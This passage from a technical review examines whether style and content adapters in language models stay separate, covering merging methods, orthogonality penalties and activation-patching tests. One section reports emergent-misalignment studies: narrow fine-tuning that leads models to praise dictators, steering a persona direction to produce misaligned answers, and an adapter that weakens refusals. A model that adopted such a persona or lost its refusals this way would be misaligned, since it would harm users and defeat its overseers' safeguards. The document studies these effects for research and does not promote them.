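F = α(1 − cos²θ_min) + β,

where θ_min is the smallest principal angle between two tasks' gradient subspaces. The fitted α is positive (1.93, with β = −0.07), so forgetting rises with separation, against expectation.

On synthetic tasks, the correlation between forgetting and the separation term, 1 − cos²θ_min, was 0.994. The tasks were artificial gradient matrices with chosen angles, and the paper doesn't explain how it calculates forgetting from them, so the near-perfect fit may reflect how the tasks were built. The fitted formula also doesn't match the amount of forgetting on real tasks. At 60° it gives 1.38, while forgetting on CIFAR-100 was about 0.13.

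For pairs of CIFAR-100 tasks, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.507, so forgetting tended to be lower at larger angles, as expected if separation helps. Steele attributes this to similar tasks being easier to transfer between and so less prone to forgetting. But that would make forgetting increase with the angle, which is the opposite of the observed correlation.

An analysis by layer gave a correlation of 0.525, with positive correlations in six of seven layers. The layers aren't independent tests, because they come from the same model and the same tasks. Even if they were independent and either sign were equally likely, at least six would be positive about 6% of the time. According to the paper, a correlation of 0.5 across eight task pairs has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9. Neither the negative nor the positive result on CIFAR-100 is strong evidence about the sign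 of the correlation.

The derivation doesn't support a positive α. It starts from the same kind of expansion as the one above and reaches the bound

F ≤ ‖g‖ ‖Δ‖ cos θ_min + (c/2)‖Δ‖²,

where g is the earlier task's gradient, Δ is the new update and c is the greatest curvature of the loss. This bound falls as the angle grows. The next line replaces it with α(1 − cos²θ_min) + β, which rises. At 0° the first expression is at its largest and the second at its smallest, and no algebraic step leads from one to the other. Steele acknowledges that the sign comes from fitting the data. So the law is at most a description of those experiments, and the part of the argument that does follow from the assumptions favours the opposite sign.

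### Constraining separately trained adapters

Zhang and Zhou's method, OSRM, constrains each adapter using the other tasks' data instead of their weights. Before training, it collects activations from the other tasks and finds the directions in which they are smallest. It sets the rows of A to these directions, so the adapter initially responds as little as possible to the other tasks' inputs. Freezing A would preserve this separation, but it hurt the adapter's accuracy on its own task, so Zhang and Zhou train A as usual.

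They merged adapters for eight language-understanding tasks by adding the scaled updates together. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Separate adapters | Merged, ordinary | Merged, OSRM | Gain from OSRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.05 | 70.04 | 76.59 | 6.55 |
| T5-large | 86.38 | 52.96 | 55.79 | 2.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84.42 | 65.68 | 68.58 | 2.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.54 | 73.22 | 74.36 | 1.14 |
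| Llama 3 8B | 87.94 | 63.28 | 72.75 | 9.47 |

OSRM improved every model, but most of the loss from merging remained. On RoBERTa-large, it closed a little over a third of the gap between merged and separate adapters. On the 8B model, more than half of the improvement came from judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 10.00 to 52.89, while the score for recognising duplicate questions fell from 81.22 to 72.56.

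The effect of OSRM also depends on the merging method. With TIES, which drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts before merging, OSRM left the 8B model's average almost unchanged (53.01 without it and 52.69 with it). With Fisher merging, which gives more weight to parameters that matter more to a task, RoBERTa-large scored 64.88 without OSRM, 71.86 when OSRM used 100 samples per task, and 62.71 when it used 1,000. Zhang and Zhou suggest that using more samples may make an adapter avoid directions that hold useful shared knowledge. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to tell such an effect, or gains of one to three points, from noise.

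OSRM showed a clear advantage only when merging more than five tasks, possibly because unwanted shifts accumulate. If seven other adapters each shift an activation by one unit, the total shift is 7 units when the shifts all point the same way and about 2.6 units when they are orthogonal. With only one other adapter, the shift is 1 unit whatever its direction. Merging just a voice adapter and a content adapter may therefore benefit less from this kind of constraint.

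These results support keeping an adapter away from the other tasks' activations, which is different from keeping two updates orthogonal. OSRM's main experiments don't include a version that constrains only the weights, but the *EDITORS* study makes that comparison for style adapters.

Liu and colleagues' method, OrthoReg, acts on the weights by adding the penalty ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²_F to the training loss, which pushes the columns of an update to be mutually perpendicular and have unit length. They summed the updates for eight image-classification tasks in three sizes of CLIP, the image–text model. Across four ways of fine-tuning, OrthoReg raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 4.2 points. It also lowered the cosine similarities between different tasks' updates.

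It is tempting to conclude that the lower cosines caused the gains, but the penalty doesn't refer to any other task. In terms of the update's singular values, including those equal to zero, it is

Σᵢ (σᵢ² − 1)².

Rotating the whole update leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty can't directly turn one task's update away from another's. It changes the update's size and spreads the update more evenly over its directions. This spreading can indirectly lower the cosine between two updates, because a single shared direction no longer dominates both. The proof that the cosines will be small assumes that the updates' directions are independent and random, which may not be true of trained updates. A control penalty that changed only the size would help show whether the angle matters.

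The accuracy ratio can also rise because the separate fine-tunes got worse. Liu and colleagues divide the merged model's accuracy by that of the separate fine-tunes, and interpret a ratio near 100% as almost no interference. With full fine-tuning of the largest model, OrthoReg raised this ratio from 89.19% to 100.08%, while the merged model's accuracy rose only from 84.07% to 88.23%. These figures imply that the separate models' average accuracy fell from about 94% to 88%. In the smallest model, it fell from about 91% to 78%. A weaker update can look more independent simply because it does less, and the disentanglement error has the same problem.

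The LoRA results are more convincing. The adapters' individual accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy after merging rose by 2.1 to 4.2 points. So OrthoReg probably makes adapters easier to merge, but it isn't clear that orthogonality between tasks is the reason.

### Separating facts from the way of answering

The experiment most like the voice–content case uses models that load facts from adapters instead of reading documents in the prompt. Su, Zhang and colleagues' *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) first trains a task adapter to learn things like the answer format and general response style, then freezes it and trains a separate knowledge adapter on each document. To answer a question, the model uses the task adapter once, together with an average of the knowledge adapters for the documents a search returns.

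They try two constraints on the input side. The soft constraint adds ‖A_T A_Kᵀ‖²_F to the loss, where A_T belongs to the task adapter and A_K to the knowledge adapter. The hard constraint builds A_K from directions orthogonal to the rows of A_T, so the overlap is exactly zero. The baseline has no separate task adapter, so each document's adapter learns both the facts and how to answer.

With three Llama models and one to ten documents per question, the baseline often got worse as documents were added. Both constrained versions were generally steadier, though neither was consistently better than the other. If overlap were the main cause of interference, one might expect the hard constraint to perform better, but it also leaves the knowledge adapter fewer directions to use, which could cancel out a benefit.

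Su and colleagues present their results as curves without exact scores, so they give no precise effect size to compare with the other methods. With 300 test questions per dataset, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. More seriously, they did not test a separate task adapter without the orthogonality constraint. Using one task adapter instead of averaging ten copies of the same habits might explain all of the improvement. Su and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

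### Two results against orthogonality

Adapters can interfere when merged even if they share few directions. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) splits each adapter into its rank-one parts and pools the parts from all the tasks. The pool's effective rank was about 70% of the sum of the adapters' effective ranks, so most of their directions were roughly independent. Summing each adapter into a single update before pooling lowered the effective rank, and the paper warns that merging such updates can cause destructive interference.

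In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that angles between updates poorly predict how well adapters combine. They trained adapters on separate subject areas of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and merged two or three at a time. They either averaged the updates directly or divided each update by its norm, averaged the directions, and set the size separately. They expected the second method to do better if overlapping directions cause interference.

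On Llama-3.1-8B, both methods scored 0.53% when merging two adapters, and they were almost as close when merging three. On Mistral-7B, all four scores were between 1.22% and 1.24%. But in a test on three subject areas, Llama scored 0.66% with no subject adapter and 12.4% with the correct one. The merged models therefore did no better than a model with no subject adapter at all. With nearly every answer wrong under both methods, accuracy can't show which one causes less interference. (The paper's results for single adapters put the average gain on SimpleQA at only 1.1 points, so even the size of the loss is uncertain.)

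Another of the paper's measures, which doesn't have this floor, compares the merged model's output probabilities with those from running the adapters separately and averaging their outputs. With two adapters, the divergence was 3.57 for one method and 3.58 for the other. With three, it was 3.95 and 3.97. The two merging methods do seem equivalent.

However, they would be nearly equivalent even if orthogonality mattered a great deal. If two updates have equal norms, both methods give a multiple of the same sum, whatever the angle between the updates. When the second method uses the average norm, its result is longer by a factor of

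√(2 / (1 + c)),

where c is the cosine between the updates. For the average cosine of about 0.15, the factor is 1.3. The experiment thus mostly compares two sizes of one merged update, with some difference in weighting when the norms are unequal. It never makes the adapters themselves more orthogonal.

The formula also explains the finding that the two methods become more alike as the cosine rises, since the factor approaches 1. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the equivalence to the updates being "nearly collinear", but a cosine of 0.15 is an angle of 81°, which is nearly orthogonal. Their results are weak evidence against a link between overlap and interference.

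The image experiment by Zhang, Ding and colleagues is a better test because it does change the orthogonality. They trained an adapter for each of 30 visual concepts and merged all 435 pairs. They generated four images per pair, or 1,740 for each merging method, and five viewers judged each comparison by majority vote. The 52.7% preference for orthogonal masks over ordinary random masks has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the true figure is probably between 50% and 55%, though the range should be a little wider because the same concepts appear in many pairs. This is enough data to rule out a large benefit. The orthogonal masks also gave slightly better image quality, which could explain the small preference.

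It is still unclear how much overlap there was to remove. Ordinary random masks leave the average inner product of the two adapters' outputs unchanged. If those outputs were already nearly orthogonal, as they often are in high dimensions, the overlap was close to zero with either kind of mask. Viewers also preferred unmasked merges to the orthogonal ones 81.3% of the time, so any benefit from orthogonality was much smaller than the damage from masking.

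The masks also differ from learned subspaces in that they assign output coordinates at random, so there is no reason to expect the next layer to treat the two sets of coordinates separately. The team found that a concept usually stayed recognisable even after removing 90% of an adapter's output coordinates. Each concept was therefore spread across many coordinates, and the next layer could read both concepts through the same weights.

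### How later layers recombine separate updates

Even if two updates change a matrix's output in orthogonal directions, those changes may not stay orthogonal. If the next step multiplies the activations by a matrix M, the changes δ₁ and δ₂ have the inner product δ₁ᵀMᵀMδ₂ afterwards. This is zero for every orthogonal pair only if MᵀM is a multiple of the identity, which means that M stretches all directions equally. Trained matrices rarely have this property.

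Normalising the residual stream before each layer reads it can let one change weaken another, even if the two are orthogonal. Suppose the normalisation divides the stream by its length. The original stream is (0, 0, 3), and the content adapter adds 1 to the second number. The length is then √10, so the second number becomes 0.32 after normalisation. If the voice adapter also adds 4 to the first number, the length rises to √26 and the normalised second number falls to 0.20. The voice adapter has weakened the content signal reaching the next layer by 38% without changing the second number directly.

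Attention mixes the adapters in two more ways. The dot product of a query q and a key k decides how much information one token takes from another. If the voice adapter changes the query by δq and the content adapter changes the key by δk, the new score is

(q + δq)ᵀ(k + δk) = qᵀk + δqᵀk + qᵀδk + δqᵀδk.

The last term exists only when both adapters are active. The adapters change different matrices, so comparing their updates matrix by matrix would not reveal this term.

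The attention weights also have to add up to 1. Suppose the token that carries the fact about the lighthouse has a score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0. The first receives 88% of the attention. If the voice adapter raises the other token's score to 2, each receives 50%, so the first token still carries the fact but contributes much less to the attention output.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, use "activation drift" for one result of such mixing, in which one adapter shifts the activations on another's inputs even though their weights look nearly orthogonal. In their example, a mathematics adapter weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests in this way. Their figures come from a simulator and pilot runs, so the example is a hypothesis about real models rather than evidence. Sivaramakrishnan and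 colleagues also attribute the poor performance of their merged adapters to shared nonlinear representations, but their comparisons of angles and scores don't test that explanation.

O-LoRA provides some evidence from real activations. In T5-base, learning a new task changed the activations on earlier tasks most in the higher layers, and the orthogonality penalty made the changes smaller. The larger changes in higher layers fit the idea that small changes build up and mix as they pass through the network. They also fit Wang, Chen and colleagues' explanation that higher layers hold more task-specific information.

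A direct test would vary the overlap and hold everything else as steady as possible. One could train the naturalist adapter several times, varying the strength of a penalty on its overlap with the Port Ennis adapter, then rescale the results to the same norm, keep the adapters that are equally good at the voice, and plot the loss of recall against the overlap score. Any penalty restricts an adapter, and a restricted adapter may do less harm, so a control group should have the same penalty aimed at a random subspace of the same dimension. If recall improves only when the penalty targets the Port Ennis subspace, overlap with that subspace was causing some of the interference.

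## What do interventions on internal directions show?

The direction in which the naturalist adapter changes the activations most may not be the one that makes the model write like a naturalist. The largest part of the change might not affect the answer at all, while a much smaller part determines the wording. Angles and cosines can't show which part matters, because they describe where the activations move and not how that movement affects later layers. An intervention tests this directly by changing only the part of the activations inside a chosen subspace while the model runs, then checking whether the behaviour changes.

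### Removing, adding and exchanging a subspace

Let h be the residual stream vector for one token after a given layer, and let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. To remove the subspace, one projects it out:

h ← h − QQᵀh,

usually at every token and sometimes at several layers. If this returns the naturalist model to plain prose, the model was using the subspace to produce the voice. If the model also forgets when the Port Ennis lighthouse opened, the subspace isn't specific to voice.

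Projecting out a subspace sets the coordinates in it to zero, which may be an unusual value for them. If a coordinate normally lies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero could damage the model regardless of what information the coordinate holds. Setting it to its average of 10 removes the information but keeps the coordinate in its usual range.

To add a direction, one picks a unit vector u in the subspace and computes

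h ← h + αsu,

where s is the typical length of h at that layer and α is the dose. A dose of 0.3 shifts the activation by 30% of its typical length. If the original model then writes like the naturalist, the direction is enough to produce the voice without any change to the weights. A large dose of almost any vector ruins the text, so it's important to raise the dose gradually and check that the answers still make sense.

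An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, exchanges a subspace between two runs. The model processes a base prompt and a source prompt, and the base run continues with

h = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base).

For example, if h_base is (1, 5), h_source is (3, 2) and the subspace is the first axis, the exchange gives (3, 5). Suppose the base is a plainly worded question about the date of the Port Ennis lighthouse, and the source is a naturalist's passage about the Dunmarrow library. Exchanging a voice subspace should then give the right date for the lighthouse in the naturalist's voice, so a single exchange tests whether the subspace carries voice and whether exchanging it leaves content unchanged.

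All these tests need a control, and the usual one is a random subspace of the same rank. It can be too weak when the test removes a subspace. A random four-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream holds about 0.1% of an activation's squared length. If the voice subspace holds 5%, projecting it out removes about 50 times as much, and removing that much of anything might change the model's style. A stricter control also matches the share of the activations that the subspace carries,

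E‖Qᵀh‖² / E‖h‖²,

where E is the average over real text. One can build such a control from random mixtures of the directions in which activations are large. For an added direction, a random vector of equal length has a similar weakness, because later layers may barely respond to it. A direction taken from another real contrast, such as a change of topic, is a better comparison.

### Learning which subspace to exchange

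The subspace can come from activation differences, or one can search for it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search for this purpose. They illustrate it with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. The network rotates them by 20° to get

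h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

then answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

The network stores the first input separately, along a direction that mixes h₁ and h₂. Rotating the hidden numbers back by 20° recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly, and exchanging the first rotated coordinate gives the right answer every time. Exchanging h₁ alone can give the wrong answer. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, exchanging the first input should turn "false and true" into "true and true", so the answer should become "true". But exchanging h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

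Distributed alignment search finds such directions by gradient descent. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task, which for the Port Ennis example could have one variable for the voice and one for the fact. Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts k perpendicular unit vectors until exchanging their subspace gives the output the causal model predicts. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges that give the predicted output. The researcher has to choose k, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it.

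Even a perfect score doesn't show what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. They found a subspace that seemed to represent the relation between the two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", with 100% accuracy, but it actually consisted of separate representations of each word. Similarly, a learned voice subspace could represent only a few of the naturalist's favourite words.

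The method can also make subspaces orthogonal by construction, because it assigns variables learned together to separate coordinates of one rotated space. If voice and content are learned this way, it would be circular to report their orthogonality as a finding. The experiment can still show whether exchanging the values in one subspace changes only that subspace's variable. Measuring overlap requires learning the two subspaces separately.

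In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this for several tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, such as answering which month is six months after August. They learned separate subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping either input worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while swapping the answer now worked. The layer therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

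They then exchanged subspaces between tasks. Copying the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model say "February", which is month 14 when counting continues past December. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct) and never produced a month. The learned subspaces for different tasks also overlapped, but overlap alone would not have shown that the model can use one task's values in another. For the naturalist, the equivalent is to learn a voice subspace from texts about Port Ennis and test whether exchanging it also changes the voice of answers about Dunmarrow.

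### A persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B

Fine-tuning on narrow content can change how a model behaves in other areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) investigates whether such training uses a subspace that the original model already has.

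To find the subspace, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a response under a neutral instruction, then ran that response through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the writer as careful. A check confirmed that the response was byte-identical in both runs, so any difference in the activations over it came from the instructions, which differed in how they described the writer but also in wording and sometimes in length. A difference in activations doesn't show that the model would act on the description.

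Nadaf repeated this for 12 pairs of instructions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. He averaged each difference over the response and pooled 24 layers, which gave 288 vectors per domain, and kept the four leading directions. The same procedure gave subspaces for style (such as formal versus casual) and topic. For each of the three contrasts, Nadaf then combined the four domains' subspaces into a shared core of rank 8.

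| Subspaces compared | Rank | Overlap score | Chance overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona in different domains | 4 | 0.513 | 0.0008 |
| Style in different domains | 4 | 0.801 | 0.0008 |
| Topic in different domains | 4 | 0.455 | 0.0008 |
| Persona core and style core | 8 | 0.182 | 0.0016 |
| Persona core and topic core | 8 | 0.097 | 0.0016 |

A change from formal to casual prose looks much the same in medicine as in code, so style's directions are naturally more consistent, and its high score doesn't make it a better candidate than persona. The overlap between the two cores is a better test of whether persona is just a kind of style. Nadaf emphasises how little they share, since 82% of the persona core is outside the style core, and the figure for topic is 90%.

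These figures support treating persona as more than style, but not as independent of it. The overlap of 0.182 is over 100 times what chance would produce. The eight squared cosines between the persona and style cores sum to about 1.5, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two cosines are appreciable. The cores therefore seem to have one or two fairly closely aligned directions and little else in common.

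Nadaf also compares 0.182 with persona's own overlap across domains, 0.513, and counts the ratio of 2.8 as evidence of separation. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because 0.513 is for rank-4 subspaces from single domains and 0.182 is for rank-8 cores that pool all four. A closer comparison would be to build one persona core from medicine and finance and another from sports and code, then compare their overlap with 0.182.

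### Directions that misaligned models share

Nadaf next examined three published adapters, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After Nadaf removed the component common to all three, the similarity between their activation shifts was 0.90. Random adapters put through the same procedure scored 0.11, which is a fairer baseline than the chance level of 0.014.

The processing can create similarity by itself. Subtracting the average from three perpendicular vectors of equal length changes their pairwise cosines from 0 to −½. This can't fully explain the random adapters' similarity, because they already scored 0.16 before Nadaf removed the common component. The model may turn even random changes into partly similar shifts. Either way, 0.90 is far above the baseline. Adapters trained on harmless advice would be a stricter comparison, because they would show how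 much of the similarity comes simply from learning to give advice.

Nadaf cites *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) for the similar earlier finding that independently trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. Nadaf goes further by extracting the subspace before any misaligned model exists, so it can't merely describe what the fine-tuning did.

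These results make it harder to separate voice from content. Adapters trained on medicine and finance shift the activations in nearly the same direction despite their different content, probably because both datasets have the same reckless author. A content adapter trained on false facts about Port Ennis might likewise learn that the speaker is unreliable. It could then overlap with any voice adapter trained on a speaker who sounds unreliable, even if the two training sets share no facts.

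### Removing and adding the persona

For the interventions, Nadaf extracted a separate persona subspace of at most four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. A second language model scored each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | With it | With a random subspace or direction |
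| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project the persona out of activations during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Project it out of an already misaligned model's activations | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Project it out of the weight gradient during training | 26.7% | 26.6% | — |
| Keep only the persona part of the weight gradient | 26.7% | 11.5% | — |
| Add the leading persona direction to the original model, at a dose of 0.3 | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

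Nadaf removed the projection before testing, so the fine-tuned weights themselves no longer produced misaligned answers. Coherence rose from about 86 to 96, so the answers were not simply too garbled to count. The experiment covered three training runs and 2,100 answers.

But the projection also eliminated the behaviour the training was meant to teach. The share of in-domain answers that followed the reckless style of the training data fell from 90.2% to zero, although the permitted drop was only five points. The experiment therefore can't show whether the projection stopped the effects of narrow training from spreading or stopped the model from learning to play a bad character at all.

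The score for narrow behaviour couldn't have settled this anyway, because it came from the same alignment scale as the score for broad misalignment, with a different threshold. Any intervention that makes all the answers look aligned will therefore count as destroying the narrow behaviour.

The random control also has a weakness: it matched the persona subspace's rank and layers but not the share of the activations that the subspace carried. Before the experiment, Nadaf checked that activations had a substantial component in the persona subspace. In at least one of its directions, the typical component was 5% or more of an activation's length, about five times the size expected in a random direction. Nadaf acknowledges that no control matched the persona subspace on this measure. The random subspace was also drawn only once and reused across the three training runs.

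Adding the persona direction gives stronger evidence that its effect is specific. Increasing the dose from 0.10 to 0.30 raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any of these doses. At a dose of 0.50, fewer than 5% of the model's answers were coherent.

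This addition used only the leading direction at each layer, whereas the removal used the whole subspace, so the two results don't quite show that the same directions are both necessary and sufficient. The removal result also depends on timing. Projecting the subspace out of an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of its misaligned answers, so the model either had other ways to produce them or could compensate for the loss.

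Subtracting a direction differs from projecting it out. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to the push making the persona coordinate negative, which gives training something to compensate for, but they ran each condition only once. Projecting out the naturalist's directions and subtracting them could similarly have opposite effects on what an adapter learns.

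### Reading and writing directions can differ

Projecting the persona out of the weight gradient prevented the updates from writing to the persona directions, but it had no effect on misalignment. To see how this can happen, suppose later layers read a persona from e₁, and the filter stops an adapter in layer 15 from writing to e₁. The adapter writes to e₂ instead. If the original weights in layer 17 copy e₂ to e₁, the persona still reaches the later layers. The update is orthogonal to the persona direction, but it still changes the activations along that direction.

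Another of Nadaf's experiments fits this account. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the outputs of six matrices in the original model, two in each of the chosen layers, then extracted the persona again. About 97% of the newly extracted persona lay inside the removed subspace. The persona remained in the residual stream because other layers also write to it.

The weights of the finished adapters were also poor indicators of misalignment. The persona directions accounted for only 0.3% of the adapters' total weight change, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf also compared several weight changes with the direction in weight space that most increased the original model's preference for misaligned answers. The three misaligned adapters had cosines of about 0.003 to 0.004 with it. A first training step on harmless chat had a cosine of 0.024, higher than the 0.019 for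 insecure code. All these values were far above the 0.000003 for a random direction, so a cosine above the random baseline was not evidence of misalignment.

For voice and content, this means that orthogonal output sides can't establish that two adapters affect separate internal directions.

However, Nadaf's comparison of activations and weights has an important weakness because the two treatments differed in more than where they were applied. The activation experiments trained adapters on seven types of matrix, while the gradient experiments trained only the two types that write to the residual stream. Each had its own baseline, and the baselines were similar (27.7% and 26.7%). Projecting the subspace out of the activations was also a stronger treatment, because it removed everything in the subspace, including what the original weights put there, whereas filtering the gradient only limited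 what training could add.

The fourth row of the table is another reason not to treat the two as completely separate. When training could write only to the persona directions, 11.5% of answers were still misaligned, and the model learned about half of the narrow behaviour. Those directions can therefore produce some of the effect, even though the model doesn't need them for it. All the results come from one model and one adapter method, so it's unclear how often reading and writing directions differ this much.

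### Can patching create the effect that it measures?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an exchange may succeed because it activates a pathway that the model normally leaves unused, rather than because the model stores the exchanged information in that subspace. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x, with hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃.

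The first hidden number varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third carries the signal. The direction halfway between the first and second axes is (1, 1, 0)/√2. Replacing the hidden component along this direction for a base input of 1 with the component for a source input of 5 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input, even though the third number hasn't changed. The replacement uses the variation in the first number to make the second nonzero.

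Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to supply the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction encoding which name came first, and measured how much an exchange along that direction reduced the log-odds of the right name. A reduction of 100% would make the two names equally likely on average.

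| What they exchanged | One feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, removing the part of the direction that has no influence on the layer's output eliminated most of the effect. Exchanging the layer's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction passed both tests. For the stream, the part removed was the one ignored by the three attention heads that an earlier study had identified as most important for the task. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the feed-forward layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, so an effective direction is weak evidence that a trained layer computes anything relevant.

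In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test would reject good explanations too. They apply it to the third hidden number in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its axis, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that using only the connected part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify even this correct direction as an illusion.

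That calculation depends on leaving the connected part at its shortened length. Exchanging a subspace requires a unit vector, which gives an output of 5. Rescaling therefore removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the problem worse. The test still fails in the toy network, because the connected part of the misleading direction lies along the same line and also gives 5. A network with only one output direction is too small for the test to distinguish the two. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has up to 768 connected dimensions, so the test can be informative there.

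Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a consistent shift of about half the log-odds matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. In a second experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only force one answer and need not work for any other fact.

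Much of the remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Wu and colleagues see the unexpected pathways as real features of the network, and note that natural variation in activations often includes directions that the next layer ignores. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their toy network are partly arbitrary, since rotating its hidden activations can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. But finding where the naturalist adapter produces its voice requires knowing which pathway the model normally uses, and an exchange that opens a different pathway doesn't show that.

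### Comparing a part with the whole

Exchanging the whole activation gives a reference that requires no search. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use it to explain why learned subspaces so often have surprisingly large effects. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, exchanging a single unit direction d changes the output by

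(w·d)(d·Δ),

and exchanging the whole activation changes it by w·Δ. If one splits the space into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the other parts push the output back.

In a two-dimensional example, Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1), so exchanging the whole activation has an effect of 1. Exchanging only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and exchanging only the perpendicular component has an effect of −0.21. The larger effect doesn't mean that the halfway direction isolates the information better. The patching illusion appears in its simplest form when w is instead (0, 1). Exchanging the whole activation then has no effect, but exchanging only the component along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

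Standard distributed alignment search tends to find these directions because its training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. In one small model judging film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that exchanging a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as exchanging the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, so that training aimed to match the effect of exchanging the whole activation. In the successful GPT-2 case, the residual stream direction also exceeded the whole stream, scoring 140.7% against 123.6%. That direction may be the right one, but its extra 17 points aren't additional evidence for it.

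Adapters make this reference easy to obtain. One runs the same text with and without the naturalist adapter, then copies the whole layer-20 activation at every token from the adapted run into the original one. The output is exactly that of a model whose adapter is active only up to layer 20. Suppose copying the whole activation raises the log-odds of the naturalist's wording by 3. If copying only its component in a four-dimensional voice subspace raises them by 2.7 on new texts and barely changes the log-odds of 1871 against 1850, that subspace is a good candidate for the part that carries the voice. If it raises them by 5 instead, the search has probably found a way to force the wording that the adapter itself doesn't use.

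## What have studies of style and content adapters found?

The closest published test of voice and content updates in text is EDITORS, which Wang and colleagues built for two practical tasks, authorship attribution (picking the author of a passage from a fixed list) and style imitation (writing a new passage as a given author would). Image-generation researchers have a similar problem when they combine an adapter for a particular subject, such as someone's dog, with an adapter for an artistic style. Most of their methods force the two adapters to be distinct. If such a method works well, the separation may have helped, but the adapters might not have been distinct without it.

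### Removing content directions from activations

EDITORS takes k input directions, the columns of V, from a content adapter trained on neutral restatements of the authors' passages. Every adapted matrix then receives (I − VVᵀ)x instead of x, both while the style adapter trains and when the finished model runs.

For attribution, the style adapter also gets a warm-up of ordinary training on the same passages before the projection begins. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on corporate news by 50 authors (CCAT50), posts by 50 bloggers (Blogs50) and books by 30 literary authors (Gutenberg30).

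| Collection | Plain fine-tuning | Projection without warm-up | Projection after warm-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCAT50 | 67.33 | 66.80 | 80.40 |
| Blogs50 | 65.33 | 62.07 | 83.80 |
| Gutenberg30 | 75.67 | 73.30 | 82.33 |

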